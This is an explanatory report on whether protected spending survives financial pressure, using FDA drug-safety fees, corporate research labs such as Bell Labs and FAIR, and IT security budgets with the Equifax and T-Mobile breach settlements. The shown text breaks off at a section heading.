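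In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, which increased the risk of heart attacks, after millions of people had taken it. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 removed the three-year limit and provided for $225 million in additional fees for drug safety over five years. It also gave the FDA more power to order companies to study a medicine's risks after approval and to change its label. Monitoring was now part of the protected budget, but it had to compete with reviews for the fees.

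### Staff cuts and the next renewal

In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 full-time jobs at the FDA but spare drug reviewers and inspectors. The spending floor gave the department a financial reason to protect reviews. But reviewers depend on colleagues who maintain databases, write policy and arrange meetings with companies, so dismissing those colleagues can slow reviews even if every reviewer stays. The announcement didn't mention the staff who monitor medicines already on sale. They may have kept their jobs, but the omission suggests that the department most wanted to be seen protecting reviews and inspections.

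The fees need a new law every five years, and the current one expires in September 2027. The FDA and the drug industry negotiated over the next period from September 2025 to February 2026. Their discussions covered the agency's workload and staffing, according to an account on Mondaq. The FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027 (Akin Gump, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*).

The proposed agreement would run from October 2027 to September 2032 and deals mostly with reviewing medicines efficiently. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes new meetings about factory problems, quicker advice on important trials and an outside study of why some applications fail at the first attempt. On drug safety, the FDA would continue to invest in Sentinel, its system for studying side effects in health records and insurance claims. It would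 also keep its target of commenting within 90 days on 90% of companies' plans to evaluate their risk-control programmes.

That balance is unsurprising, because drug companies pay the fees and help negotiate what the FDA will do with them. The companies notice immediately if a review is late, while patients who might suffer from an undiscovered side effect don't yet know they are at risk. The safety target again measures how quickly the agency replies, which is a poor measure of whether it discovers harms.

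Using fees for safety monitoring also puts that work at risk if Congress fails to renew the law in time, because the FDA would lose fee income for monitoring as well as for reviews. Before 2007, monitoring got too little from the fees but depended less on their renewal.

### What the right to sell protects

A licence protects a budget better than a promise to staff does when a company runs short of money. Staff trust benefits the company over years, so executives value it less when they think the company may not last that long. But the licence protects this month's sales, which a company in trouble needs even more than usual. If a medicine earns £500 million a year, a six-month suspension would cost £250 million in revenue. Saving £3 million on drug safety is not worthwhile if it raises the chance of such a suspension by even two percentage points, because the expected loss of revenue is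 then £5 million.

This argument is strongest for a medicine that patients could easily replace. If they depend on it, a suspension would hurt them as well as the company, which gives the regulator a good reason not to act. Regulators face the same problem as the government that promises never to build flood defences. They want companies to believe that they will lose their licence if they neglect their duties, but once the neglect has happened, withdrawing a cancer drug may do more harm than leaving it on sale. The MHRA took no action to suspend Roche's medicines. A fine is a more believable threat because it avoids this harm to patients, but in the first ten years of the EU's procedure for fines, the only company to go through it paid nothing.

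The duty also protects only the minimum that a regulator will accept. Suppose a company employs 60 people in drug safety and could satisfy inspectors with 45. The other 15 might be studying an odd pattern among elderly patients, or checking whether other departments pass on the safety reports they receive. In a bad year the company could dismiss all 15 and still meet every deadline and keep its licence.

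## Corporate research laboratories: spending tied to a protected income

Some companies employed hundreds of scientists for decades to do research with no product in view. No law required this, whereas a drug company can lose the right to sell a medicine if it neglects safety monitoring. The companies could afford the research because competitors could not easily take away their main source of income. The best-documented example is Bell Labs, which belonged to the American telephone company AT&T and whose scientists invented the transistor.

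### How telephone callers paid for Bell Labs

Until 1984 AT&T owned the main long-distance network, the equipment maker Western Electric, and the local companies that served more than 80% of American telephone subscribers. Together they formed the Bell System, a regulated monopoly. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) reports that most of the local companies paid for research through a levy on their service revenues, with the approval of state regulators. In 1982 the local companies paid $464.5 million for fundamental research and systems engineering, Bolter and McConnaughey report. Western Electric paid separately for the design of particular products, and its payments made up 60% of Bell Labs' budget in 1979.

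Research was a small part of Bell Labs' work. In 1981 the labs had over 24,000 staff, about 6% of them in the research area, according to *Memories* (Noll, 2015), by an engineer who worked there in the 1960s. Before the break-up, research cost about $300 million a year at its peak and employed 1,200 researchers, according to *Report of Workshop on Basic Research in Telecommunication* (Noll, 2003). The local companies had about 87 million lines in 1983, so if callers had paid for all of the research, the cost would have been about 29 cents per line a month.

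This arrangement left AT&T with little reason to cut research. *The Decline of a Research Jewel* (Fox, 2003) reviews a book in which Narain Gehani, a former Bell Labs researcher, writes that the laboratory "did not cost AT&T anything", because regulators let the company charge rates that covered it and guaranteed a minimum profit. If AT&T had cut research by $100 million, regulators could have lowered its rates by the same amount at their next review, and shareholders would have gained nothing from then on. Rob Calderbank, who took part in Noll's workshop, argued that the guaranteed return even rewarded AT&T for investing more.

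AT&T also had a political motive. According to *At Bell Labs, Hard Times Take Toll on Pure Research* (Berman, 2003), the labs showed the company's commitment to the national interest and so helped deflect criticism of its market power.

Protected money was not always well spent. Berman writes that researchers could get approval for elaborate equipment within two days. Noll recalls that departments lost their allowance for equipment that had not arrived by the end of the year, so, with management's tacit consent, they sometimes ordered goods and took delivery of empty boxes to keep the approval.

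The monopoly also hurt callers in ways that didn't appear on their bills. The Bell System didn't offer coloured telephones until 1955, almost 30 years after independent companies did. It banned customers from attaching other firms' equipment until the government intervened. It was also slow to adopt some of its own laboratory's inventions, because the lack of competition that let it afford the research also made using the results less urgent.

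### The break-up of 1984

In 1974 the US Department of Justice sued AT&T, accusing it of using its control of local lines to shut out competitors. The settlement separated the local companies from AT&T on 1 January 1984 and ended their payments to Bell Labs. AT&T kept most of the laboratory and still funded it through a levy on revenue. But it now faced aggressive competitors for that revenue, and any cut in research spending now raised its pre-tax profit by the same amount.

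The local companies could not refuse the levy while AT&T owned them. Once independent, they set up a joint laboratory, Bellcore, which they agreed to fund for an initial five to seven years or so and later sold. By 2003, according to Noll's workshop report, they supported no basic research.

Research at Bell Labs did not shrink soon after 1984, which suggests that protected income was not the only thing sustaining it. Noll (1987), in *Bell system R&D activities*, found no major change in staffing or funding, though he worried about how stable the funding would be. Later headcounts rose and then fell steeply.

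| Approximate number of researchers | Around 1980 | 1990s | 2001 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell System and all its successor companies | 1,200 | 1,920 | 1,570 | – |
| Bell Labs only | 1,200 | 1,100 | 600 | 400 |
| Physical sciences at Bell Labs | 300–400 | 110 | 60 | – |

Noll collected the figures in the first row, and the National Research Council published them. Most of the other rows come from Berman and Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (2001). The sources may not have counted researchers in the same way, so only the large differences matter.

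Between 1981 and 1997, the number of researchers across all the companies rose by 60%. Over roughly the same period, the physical sciences group at Bell Labs lost about two-thirds of its people. Some of them moved to other successor companies, but participants in the 2003 workshop thought that research had shifted towards short-term, practical work even as the total number of researchers grew. The Star-Ledger reported that projects at AT&T's own remaining laboratory eventually had to improve profits within months rather than years.

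### Lucent and the 1% rule

In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent Technologies, which took the Bell Labs name and most of the laboratory. Lucent spent roughly 1% of its revenue on Bell Labs research, which the National Research Council suggested might be best practice for a large equipment maker. The arrangement worked while telecommunications boomed. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* described a "remarkable resurgence" at the end of the 1990s, when scores of scientists were still working on ideas that might not pay off for decades.

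Then Lucent's customers stopped buying. The company lost more than $28 billion in two years and at one point dimmed its hallway lights to save money. Its research budget fell from $350 million in the mid-1990s to about $115 million by 2003. If a company's revenue had fallen to $11.5 billion, a research budget of $115 million would still meet a rule that set research spending at 1% of revenue.

Lucent also sold or spun off five large businesses, and some researchers went with them. One of these businesses, the chip maker Agere, took 275 Bell Labs scientists and soon laid off many of them. The physicist Philip Platzman told Physics Today that after Lucent sold its fibre-optics business, he had practically nobody down the hall to ask about an idea in that field. Gehani noted that each split left the parent company with fewer businesses that could use a discovery, so it was interested in fewer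 areas of research.

In the spring of 2002, managers reviewed all 50 research projects for the first time in the laboratory's history and ranked them by quality and relevance to the company. The speech group, which had spent decades teaching computers to talk, knew it was in danger. In about a month, some of its members designed a system to analyse and answer customers' emails and phone calls automatically. Jeff Jaffe, the research director, admired the plan but turned it down because he couldn't fund work that wasn't research. The group also did badly in the review, because Jaffe thought its field was mature and the next breakthrough far off. Lucent laid off the group's last members in November.

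Jaffe's strict definition of research stopped a group from justifying its cost and did not save its existing work, although such a definition should prevent a firm from spending reserved money on something else. His judgement of the field may still have been right, and closing a weak project to keep a stronger one is the "winner-picking" that economists expect of a good head office. Some researchers also liked the new regime. Rod Alferness, who worked on optical networks, said there was "double joy" in seeing research put to use.

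By 2008, after the French company Alcatel had bought Lucent, only four scientists remained in Bell Labs' fundamental physics department, according to a *Nature* report summarised in Laser Focus World's *Staff says Bell Labs has ended basic physics research* (2008). In Physics Today's *The Bell Tolls for Bell Labs*, the head of research replied that about 20% of his 850 staff, or 170 people, did undirected research. Both counts could be correct, since many of the 170 probably worked in mathematics, computing or networks.

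### Xerox, IBM, DuPont and Microsoft

Other companies had no regulator that let them pass research costs on to customers, but several had something close to a monopoly. Noll's workshop report lists the old Bell System, "IBM of the past" and the Microsoft of 2003 as real or virtual monopolies that could pay for basic research out of monopoly profits.

| Laboratory | Who paid | Who could stop paying | The crunch | What happened |
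|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs before 1984 | Callers, through regulated rates | Regulators and courts | An antitrust case | The settlement ended the local companies' levy |
| Xerox PARC | Xerox, mostly from photocopiers | Xerox's executives | Cheaper rival copiers, then a financial crisis around 2000 | Xerox made it a separate company in 2002 |
| IBM Research | IBM, largely from mainframe computers | IBM's executives | Record losses in the early 1990s | It survived with less fundamental physics |
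| DuPont's central research | DuPont's chemical businesses | Executives under pressure from shareholders | A hedge fund's campaign in 2015, then a merger with Dow | DuPont cut it and merged it with engineering |
| Microsoft Research | Microsoft, mostly from Windows and Office | Microsoft's executives | None on this scale | It survived, but lost its Silicon Valley laboratory in 2014 |

Researchers at Xerox's PARC laboratory in Palo Alto developed the screen of windows and icons that most personal computers now use. Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from it, so the invention didn't help PARC much in arguments about its budget. When Xerox turned PARC into a separate company responsible for its own profits and losses, PARC gained more control over its work, but Xerox was no longer obliged to fund it.

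A laboratory can outlast the income that made it possible, as IBM's did. IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993 as customers moved from mainframes to cheaper machines. It cut research and tied more of it to products and customers, but it didn't close the laboratory. Ten years later, Calderbank still named IBM as a company with a long tradition of supporting basic research.

Steady profits protected DuPont's central research laboratory only while shareholders tolerated the executives' choices. The hedge fund Trian bought a stake in the company, argued that it should split up and questioned its spending on central research. Trian narrowly lost a shareholder vote in May 2015, but within a year DuPont had agreed to merge with Dow and begun to dismantle the laboratory, whose scientists had invented nylon.

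Microsoft Research has survived since its founding in 1991, but Microsoft has not made an annual loss in that time, so the laboratory's survival is weak evidence of how well it would withstand one. It came close to being tested in 2000, when a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two, but an appeals court overturned the order the following year.

Google tried protecting employees' time instead of a laboratory's budget. Its founders told investors in a 2004 letter that they encouraged employees to spend 20% of their time on whatever they thought would most benefit the company. A manager can take this time back without cancelling anything, by giving an engineer enough ordinary work to fill five days. Marissa Mayer, a former Google executive, later said that it was really "120% time", meaning that people did their own projects on top of a full job.

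### Fewer papers and more patents

Famous laboratories might be exceptions, so Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, counted scientific papers by company employees. Their main sample was 4,068 listed American firms that did R&D and held at least one patent, with 452,297 papers between 1980 and 2006. Participation in scientific research fell over that period, partly because new firms published little or nothing, but firms with established research programmes also cut back markedly. The decline was clearest in high-quality papers, while large firms took out more patents.

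*Killing the Golden Goose* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier version with a smaller sample, covers 1,014 firms. It reports that the number of papers, weighted by citations from other scientists and measured against each firm's stock of R&D, fell between 1980 and 2007 by 66% of the sample average. Total R&D spending as a share of sales stayed stable within firms, so the R&D budget alone would not have revealed the decline.

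Investors' valuations also shifted from scientific papers toward patents. In 1980 a firm with 10% more papers was worth about 0.7% more on the stock market than an otherwise similar firm. By 2007 the difference was about 0.2%. Over the same period, the difference for a firm with 10% more patents rose from about 0.7% to 1.8%.

Arora and colleagues found that firms published less in basic science journals, with no clear decline in applied ones. This is evidence against the explanation that firms kept doing science but stopped publishing it to hide results from competitors. Secrecy should have reduced applied papers most, because they are the most likely to reveal something commercially useful.

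They also found that firms whose sales became concentrated in fewer lines of business cut their publishing most. This fits what Gehani saw at Lucent. A company that makes many things has a better chance of using an unexpected discovery. But a company in trouble may sell businesses and cut research at the same time, so the narrower focus may not have caused all the cuts.

### Does competition starve research?

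A company that pays for a discovery gains if it can use the result in its own products and loses if a competitor uses it first. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) measured both effects by checking whose patents cited about 800,000 company papers from 1980 to 2015. Firms did more research when their own later patents drew on it, and less when their rivals' patents did.

Openly published research is especially vulnerable to competition. Suppose a discovery costs $10 million and is worth $15 million in the firm's own products. If no competitor can use it, the firm gains $5 million. If a rival reads the paper and takes $8 million of that value, the firm loses $3 million, even though the discovery is just as useful to the world.

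Cheap imports put pressure on profits more directly. Arora and colleagues found that American firms facing more competition from China did less science and spent less on R&D, but patented more. Autor and co-authors (2020) also found that Chinese competition reduced American firms' sales, profits and R&D spending, but that patenting fell too. They adjusted for industries' existing patenting trends, which may explain the disagreement. Bloom and colleagues found that Chinese competition raised patenting in twelve European countries and, in a smaller sample of 459 firms, R&D spending too.

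Aghion and co-authors (2005) offer a theory that is consistent with some of these differences. In a simplified version with invented numbers, two equally good firms each earn $10 million a year, and either would earn $50 million if it pulled ahead, so innovating is worth $40 million. Fiercer competition cuts each firm's earnings to $2 million while they are level, which raises the reward for pulling ahead to $48 million. For a firm that has fallen behind and earns nothing, the same change cuts the value of catching up from $10 million to $2 million.

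Competition therefore spurs close rivals and discourages laggards. Aghion and co-authors found that patenting by British companies from 1973 to 1994 rose with competition up to a point, then fell. In Autor and co-authors' study, the damage was greatest among firms that were already less profitable, which is consistent with the theory.

Both the theory and the British data concern innovations that give a firm a lead over its competitors. Much of the work at Bell Labs gave AT&T no such lead. Astronomers there won a Nobel Prize for discovering the afterglow of the Big Bang, but the discovery didn't help AT&T sell telephone calls. Competition can increase invention overall and still eliminate this kind of research, so evidence that competition raises patenting doesn't show whether a long-range research budget will survive it.

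The break-up of the Bell System is the nearest thing to an experiment. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in Bell's fields with those in similar fields where it had not been active. After the break-up, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields, an increase of 1,065. The Bell companies' own patents fell by 24%, about 107 a year, but the number of their most important inventions did not.

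The study is good evidence that the monopoly had been holding back other inventors, and it suggests that the public gained more from competition than it lost from a weaker Bell Labs. But it can't show how much was lost when fundamental research later declined. Its main estimates stop in 1990, before the deepest research cuts, and participants in the 2003 workshop estimated that basic research usually takes 10 to 20 years to produce practical results.

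### Were universities simply cheaper?

Companies may have cut back these laboratories because they found a better source of research, rather than because money ran short. When General Electric opened its laboratory in 1900, few university scientists could have told it which material would make a good light-bulb filament. In the Fuqua School of Business's *The New Architecture of American Innovation*, Arora explains that universities grew enormously with federal money after the Second World War, and companies could get both discoveries and trained scientists from them. Start-ups turned the discoveries into products, and large firms bought the start-ups. For the most part, he thinks, the large firms "were acting rationally in pulling back".

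Several facts support him. Patents kept citing scientific papers at the same rate, and the cited papers were no older than before, so companies still needed science. Firms with more than 10,000 employees did 73% of company-funded R&D in 1985 and 51% in 2008. Members of Lucent's speech group found jobs at the University of Illinois, Oxford and IBM, and two of them planned to continue their project by email.

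Buying start-ups did not replace the lost research. When Arora and colleagues added the papers of acquired companies to those of their buyers, the total number of papers still fell. Scientists whose firms were bought between 1985 and 1996 published about as much afterwards as before, but those whose firms were bought between 1997 and 2004 published much less. The buyers apparently wanted the start-ups' inventions and had little use for further science.

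The number of Bell Labs researchers halved between 1999 and 2001, as Lucent's sales collapsed. Cheaper suppliers can't explain that timing either, because universities could not have improved enough in two years to account for so large a cut. It is plausible that the fall in sales determined when the laboratory shrank, and that the availability of outside research helps to explain why no company rebuilt it once business improved.

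Whether universities and start-ups can do the work also depends on the field. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues conclude in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (2025) that the new division of labour may have brought gains in some sectors but left a gap in others. Arora says that it works well for medicines and software but badly for advanced materials, which take years of expensive development before anyone knows who will buy them. He also finds it hard to imagine a start-up managing a project like Google's machine translation, which needed linguists, software engineers and designers of a new type of chip to work together.

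### Meta's FAIR

Facebook, now Meta, founded its AI research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013 under the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Like Bell Labs, it hired prominent scientists, let them publish and drew on the profits of a dominant business, in this case advertising.

In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared the newly hired group building its next large models. Alexandr Wang, who ran the division, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision. Meta wasn't short of money. Its revenue from July to September was about $51 billion, 26% more than a year earlier, and it was planning to spend even more on data centres. But its latest models had disappointed, and competitors were ahead.

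Lucent's research shrank because the income that paid for it had gone. FAIR lost people while Meta's income was growing, because Meta's executives wanted to catch up with rivals and thought a smaller organisation would do it faster. A protected income can keep a laboratory safe from a cash shortage, but when a firm is trying to catch up with rivals, that income may give executives more money to spend on something else. Shareholders could force cuts at DuPont, but outsiders did not force the cut at FAIR, since Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the votes.

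LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would develop AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves. By the start of 2026, that line of research was therefore at a start-up, as Arora's account of modern innovation would predict. Outside investors may be more patient than Meta was, but if they stop funding the start-up, it has no advertising business to pay for its computers.

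## IT security: spending that follows breaches, customers and legal orders

Most firms don't need a licence to run a computer network, so an IT security department usually lacks the legal backing of a drug safety department. It also has no protected income like Bell Labs had. But attackers can exploit a firm that neglects security. A successful attack can halt sales, bring lawsuits and force executives out. Courts, regulators, insurers and customers may then insist on better protection.

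### How much is worth spending

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published what is still a standard model of security spending. A firm calculates its expected loss by multiplying the chance that someone will attack it this year, the chance that an attack will succeed (its vulnerability), and the loss that a successful attack would cause. It then chooses how much to spend on top of its existing protection (*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, 2025). Each extra pound usually saves less than the one before, so the firm should stop when the last pound spent reduces its expected loss by one pound.

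Suppose a retailer has a 50% chance of being attacked in a given year, and a 40% chance that the attack succeeds and costs it £10 million. Its expected loss is £2 million a year. Suppose also that spending £z million on security reduces this to £2/(1 + 2z) million.

| Extra security spending | Remaining expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £2,000,000 | £2,000,000 |
| £250,000 | £1,333,000 | £1,583,000 |
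| £500,000 | £1,000,000 | £1,500,000 |
| £750,000 | £800,000 | £1,550,000 |
| £1,000,000 | £667,000 | £1,667,000 |

The retailer should spend £500,000. It will still have a 10% chance of a breach each year, so a breach doesn't prove that a firm spent too little.

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, in the two main families of cases they studied, the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The reason is easiest to see when each extra pound removes the same proportion of the remaining risk:

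1. Call the expected loss K. Spending z reduces it to K·e^(−az), where a measures how well the spending works.
2. The last pound saves exactly one pound when aK·e^(−az) = 1, which gives z = ln(aK)/a.
3. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(aK)/(aK). The share is zero when aK is 1, reaches its maximum of 1/e when aK is e (about 2.7), and then falls.

Security that barely works isn't worth buying, and if it works extremely well, the firm needs to spend only a little on it. The 37% is an upper limit, which for the retailer would be £740,000, well above the best amount to spend.

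The ceiling can fail when protection is useless until it is complete. If a £1.5 million system did nothing until the retailer finished it and then removed the whole £2 million expected loss, it would be worth buying even though it cost 75% of that loss. *SECAdvisor* (2023) describes a published counterexample and a proof that the ceiling holds if the share of the remaining risk that each extra pound removes never rises.

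Attackers also respond to what a firm spends. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who invests only when an attack is profitable, and finds that a defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. The best amount can also jump from a large sum to nothing. For a firm near that threshold, a small budget cut could do a lot of damage.

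In Gordon and Loeb's model, a crunch lowers the best security budget even if the danger stays the same. If the retailer could turn each pound into £2.25 elsewhere, it should stop spending on security once an extra pound would save less than £2.25. Its best budget would fall from £500,000 to about £167,000.

### Losses that fall on other people

The retailer's figures leave out what customers lose in a breach, such as money taken by fraudsters and days spent sorting it out. Suppose the customers' expected loss starts at £6 million a year and falls in the same proportion as the retailer's. The best amount to spend, counting everyone's losses, is then £1.5 million. The extra £1 million would save the customers £1.5 million but the retailer only £500,000, so a self-interested retailer won't spend it.

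Gordon and colleagues extended the model in 2015 to include harm to outsiders. They found that this harm raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of the outsiders' expected loss, according to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024). A firm can therefore follow the original model and still spend too little, which is the main economic argument for letting a court or regulator set a minimum.

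### Security budgets in three squeezes

Security budgets looked safe in 2008. The research firm Forrester found that security's share of IT operating budgets had risen from 7.2% in 2007 to 11.7% in 2008, and that firms planned to raise it to 12.6% in 2009, according to IT World Canada. Forrester's *IT Security Spending On The Rise* reports that only 6% of more than 1,200 North American decision-makers surveyed expected to cut security budgets in 2009.

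In April 2009, however, more than 70% of 1,500 American security professionals said the downturn had reduced their budgets in the previous six months, and roughly half had seen layoffs in their departments. Security Magazine reported these results from a survey by (ISC)², a professional association. In a Deloitte survey of over 200 IT workers, covered by eWeek, 32% reported cuts. The surveys had different respondents, so they can't show how many firms changed their plans. Still, even Deloitte's figure is five times the share of Forrester's respondents who had expected cuts. By September, Forrester itself was predicting flat or declining budgets and said managers would no longer "write blank checks" for security.

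The pandemic had a different effect. In December 2019 the research firm Gartner expected security spending to grow by 8.7% in 2020. In June Gartner (2020) cut that forecast to 2.4%, and in July it predicted that total IT spending would fall by 7.3%. If both forecasts were right, security's share of IT spending rose by about a tenth. But this is weak evidence that firms protect security spending when money is short, because the figures are forecasts and the pandemic also increased the need for security by suddenly forcing millions of people to work from home.

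For later years, the fullest figures come from an annual survey of security chiefs by the advisory firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. The table combines figures from IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025), which covers 587 security chiefs, with 2026 figures from Hinton's *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* (2026). The 2026 survey covered 500 security chiefs.

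| Year | Average budget growth | Respondents with flat or reduced budgets | Security as a share of IT spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | – | 8.6% |
| 2021 | 16% | 35% | 9.9% |
| 2022 | 17% | 22% | 9.9% |
| 2023 | 6% | 37% | 11.6% |
| 2024 | 8% | 38% | 11.9% |
| 2025 | 4% | 53% | 10.9% |
| 2026 | 5% | 55% | – |

Open cuts were uncommon throughout, peaking in 2025, when about one security chief in seven reported a smaller budget. More often, firms stopped increasing the budget. With prices rising by 3% a year, a flat budget buys about 3% less each year. Security's share of IT spending can also fall without anyone deciding that security matters less. It fell in 2025 even though the average security budget grew, because firms were spending more on AI and cloud computing.

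The reasons security chiefs gave in 2026 for changes in their budgets suggest that those budgets depend heavily on the firm's finances. Among chiefs whose budgets had shrunk, 78% cited companywide cost-cutting. Among those whose budgets had grown, 48% cited greater business or operational risk, and only 3% cited a major breach in their industry. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the survey report's conclusion that ownership and financial performance matter most. Security budgets rose at 71% of venture-backed companies and 52% of publicly listed ones.

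Staffing suffered more than the totals suggest. The average security team grew by 31% in 2022 but by 7% in 2025, when only 11% of security chiefs said they had enough people. Steve Martano of Artico Search said that security chiefs often get money for tools but not for staff to use them. This preference makes sense for a cautious finance director, because letting a tool's contract expire is easier than dismissing an engineer, but it can leave expensive software half used.

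### What security chiefs can't tell us

Estimates of growth vary widely between surveys. The consultancy BCG surveyed about 300 security leaders worldwide and reported that spending grew 12% in 2025, three times IANS's figure. ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* reports growth of 5% in 2026, the same as IANS. Tarre (2026), in *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list*, reports on a survey paid for by Exabeam, which sells security software. Of its 750 respondents, 95% planned increases for 2026 and 74% expected double-digit growth.

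Part of the gap is between expected and actual budgets. In the 2026 IANS survey, 64% of security chiefs expected a larger budget the following year, but only 45% had just received one. The gap also depends on which firms are surveyed. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* describes a benchmark of retail and hospitality companies in which security made up 5.8% of IT spending, about half the IANS average.

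Average budget growth can also mislead. In 2026 it was 5%, but median growth was zero. Ten firms would produce the same figures if nine kept their budgets flat and one raised its budget by 50%.

Security chiefs know their own budgets and can say whether an order for software or a request for staff went through, so the surveys are useful for following changes from year to year within one series. But the respondents have an interest in seeming short of money, and IANS suggests that they use its figures to argue for more. The surveys also leave out firms too small to have a security chief, and they can't show whether the spending stopped any attacks.

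### Spending after a breach

Many firms spend more on security after being attacked. In IBM's annual study of about 600 breached organisations, 63% planned to increase security investment in 2024, and 49% in 2025. These figures cover plans, not how much firms went on to spend. Firms seldom publish their security budgets, so there is little good evidence about how large the increase usually is or how long it lasts. The increase may well fade, as drug companies' attention to safety did after serious errors.

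Part of the increase also goes on responding to the breach. Suppose a firm raises its security budget from £5 million to £8 million, and spends £2 million of the increase on investigators, lawyers and letters to customers. That leaves £1 million more for prevention, so the following year the firm could cut the budget to £6 million without spending less on prevention.

The best evidence on timing comes from American healthcare. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, found that organisations that invested before a breach had fewer security failures than those that invested in response to one, and got more for their money. Better-run organisations may both invest early and suffer fewer breaches, so timing may not explain the whole difference. Early investment also had less effect when the government required it, which suggests that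 court-ordered spending may improve security less than voluntary spending.

### Equifax and the billion-dollar minimum

Equifax collects financial records on most American adults and sells credit reports to lenders. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building websites, announced a serious flaw and released a fix. Equifax told its staff to install the fix within 48 hours, but they missed a website where customers disputed errors in their records. Hackers got in through that site in May, stayed until the end of July and took the personal details of about 147 million people. An inspection device should have detected the theft, but it couldn't read encrypted traffic because a digital certificate had expired.

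In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million to settle claims by federal agencies, states and consumers. BenefitsPRO (2019) put the initial fund for consumers at $380.5 million. Equifax also accepted a court-enforceable consent order that required it to spend at least $1 billion over five years on "data security and related technology", according to Security Magazine.

That averages $200 million a year, or nearly 6% of Equifax's 2019 revenue. The average firm in the IANS survey spent about 0.5% of its revenue on security in 2020. Equifax had more to protect than most firms, but "related technology" is also a broad category. If replacing an old data centre made customers' records safer, the company could argue that the cost counted.

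MLex's *Equifax set to pay out most expensive data breach settlement to date* gives a different figure, $1.25 billion over three years. That matches a technology and security programme Equifax had already announced for 2018 to 2020, so the two figures may describe different commitments. If so, the legal minimum was at first well below what the company already planned to spend, and it mainly served to prevent cuts in later years.

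The settlement also included duties that money alone couldn't satisfy. According to the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, Equifax's board or one of its committees had to certify the company's compliance every year. Every two years, an outside assessor had to examine the security programme, take samples, interview employees and give the evidence for any conclusions. These checks fit what went wrong in 2017 better than the spending minimum, because the Struts patch was free and renewing a certificate costs very little. Equifax needed an accurate list of its systems and someone to check that staff had followed instructions.

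Equifax planned to finance the settlement payments with its existing borrowing capacity, and the settlement didn't put it in a severe cash shortage. Its experience therefore can't show whether the minimum would have survived if the company had been struggling to pay its bills.

### T-Mobile's $150 million

In August 2021 the mobile phone company T-Mobile US discovered that a hacker had stolen names, Social Security numbers and driving licence details. The breach affected 76.6 million people and was the company's fifth in four years, according to Android Central's *T-Mobile to pay $350M to settle a class-action lawsuit*.

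In July 2022 T-Mobile agreed to put $350 million into a fund for customers and their lawyers. It also promised to spend $150 million on data security and related technology in 2022 and 2023, on top of its budgeted baseline, the law firm Hunton reported. T-Mobile admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2022).

The baseline was meant to prevent crowding out, but it works only if the company can't lower it afterwards. A company that expected to spend $400 million next year could budget $350 million, add $50 million under the settlement and report that it had complied. The FDA's spending floor is harder to evade because it is based on what the agency actually spent in 1997.

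The extra $75 million a year was modest for a company with revenue of about $80 billion. If T-Mobile had been spending 0.48% of revenue on security, the average in the 2022 IANS survey, the settlement raised its security budget by about a fifth. Very large companies usually spend a smaller percentage, so the proportional increase may have been larger. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) gives typical budgets of about $1 million for companies with revenue of up to $100 million and over $30 million for those above $10 billion.

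T-Mobile then had more breaches. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, investigated one in 2022 and two in 2023. The largest affected 37 million people, according to Claims Journal's *US Reaches $31.5 Million Settlement With T-Mobile Over Data Breaches* (2024). The $150 million may still have helped. The intruder in the largest breach started taking data in late November 2022, only four months after T-Mobile announced the settlement, and a large company can take longer than that to choose a supplier. Nobody knows how many breaches T-Mobile would have had without the extra money.

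The FCC's settlement with T-Mobile in September 2024 required the company to pay a $15.75 million penalty and spend another $15.75 million on security over two years, Hunton reported. This second spending minimum was only about a tenth of the first, but the settlement also required T-Mobile to make its systems check each request for access, even from inside its network, and to adopt login methods that a fake website can't defeat.

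### Does a spending floor buy security?

A legal minimum is good at preventing open cuts to the security budget. An Equifax finance director who wanted to save $50 million in 2020 could not simply take it from security if that would break a court order. A minimum is much worse at getting the money spent on what the firm needs. Near the end of a year, the quickest way to spend $20 million is to buy software, even if the firm needs ten engineers who will take nine months to hire.

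A fixed minimum can also be too high, which makes the firm pay for useless work, or too low, which may give executives a figure they can call sufficient. In the retailer's case, the right amount for the retailer and its customers together would have been £1.5 million. To order that amount, a court would have needed to know the customers' losses and how well security works, and the firm itself can only guess at both.

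Orders that specify results avoid some of this. A court can require a firm to correct serious flaws within 14 days and let it decide how much to spend. But inspectors then have to check the work, which takes more skill than adding up invoices. Legal spending minimums also expire. T-Mobile's lasted two years and Equifax's five, and a firm that regarded the extra spending as a penalty has a strong reason to stop when the order ends.

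### Regulators, insurers and large customers

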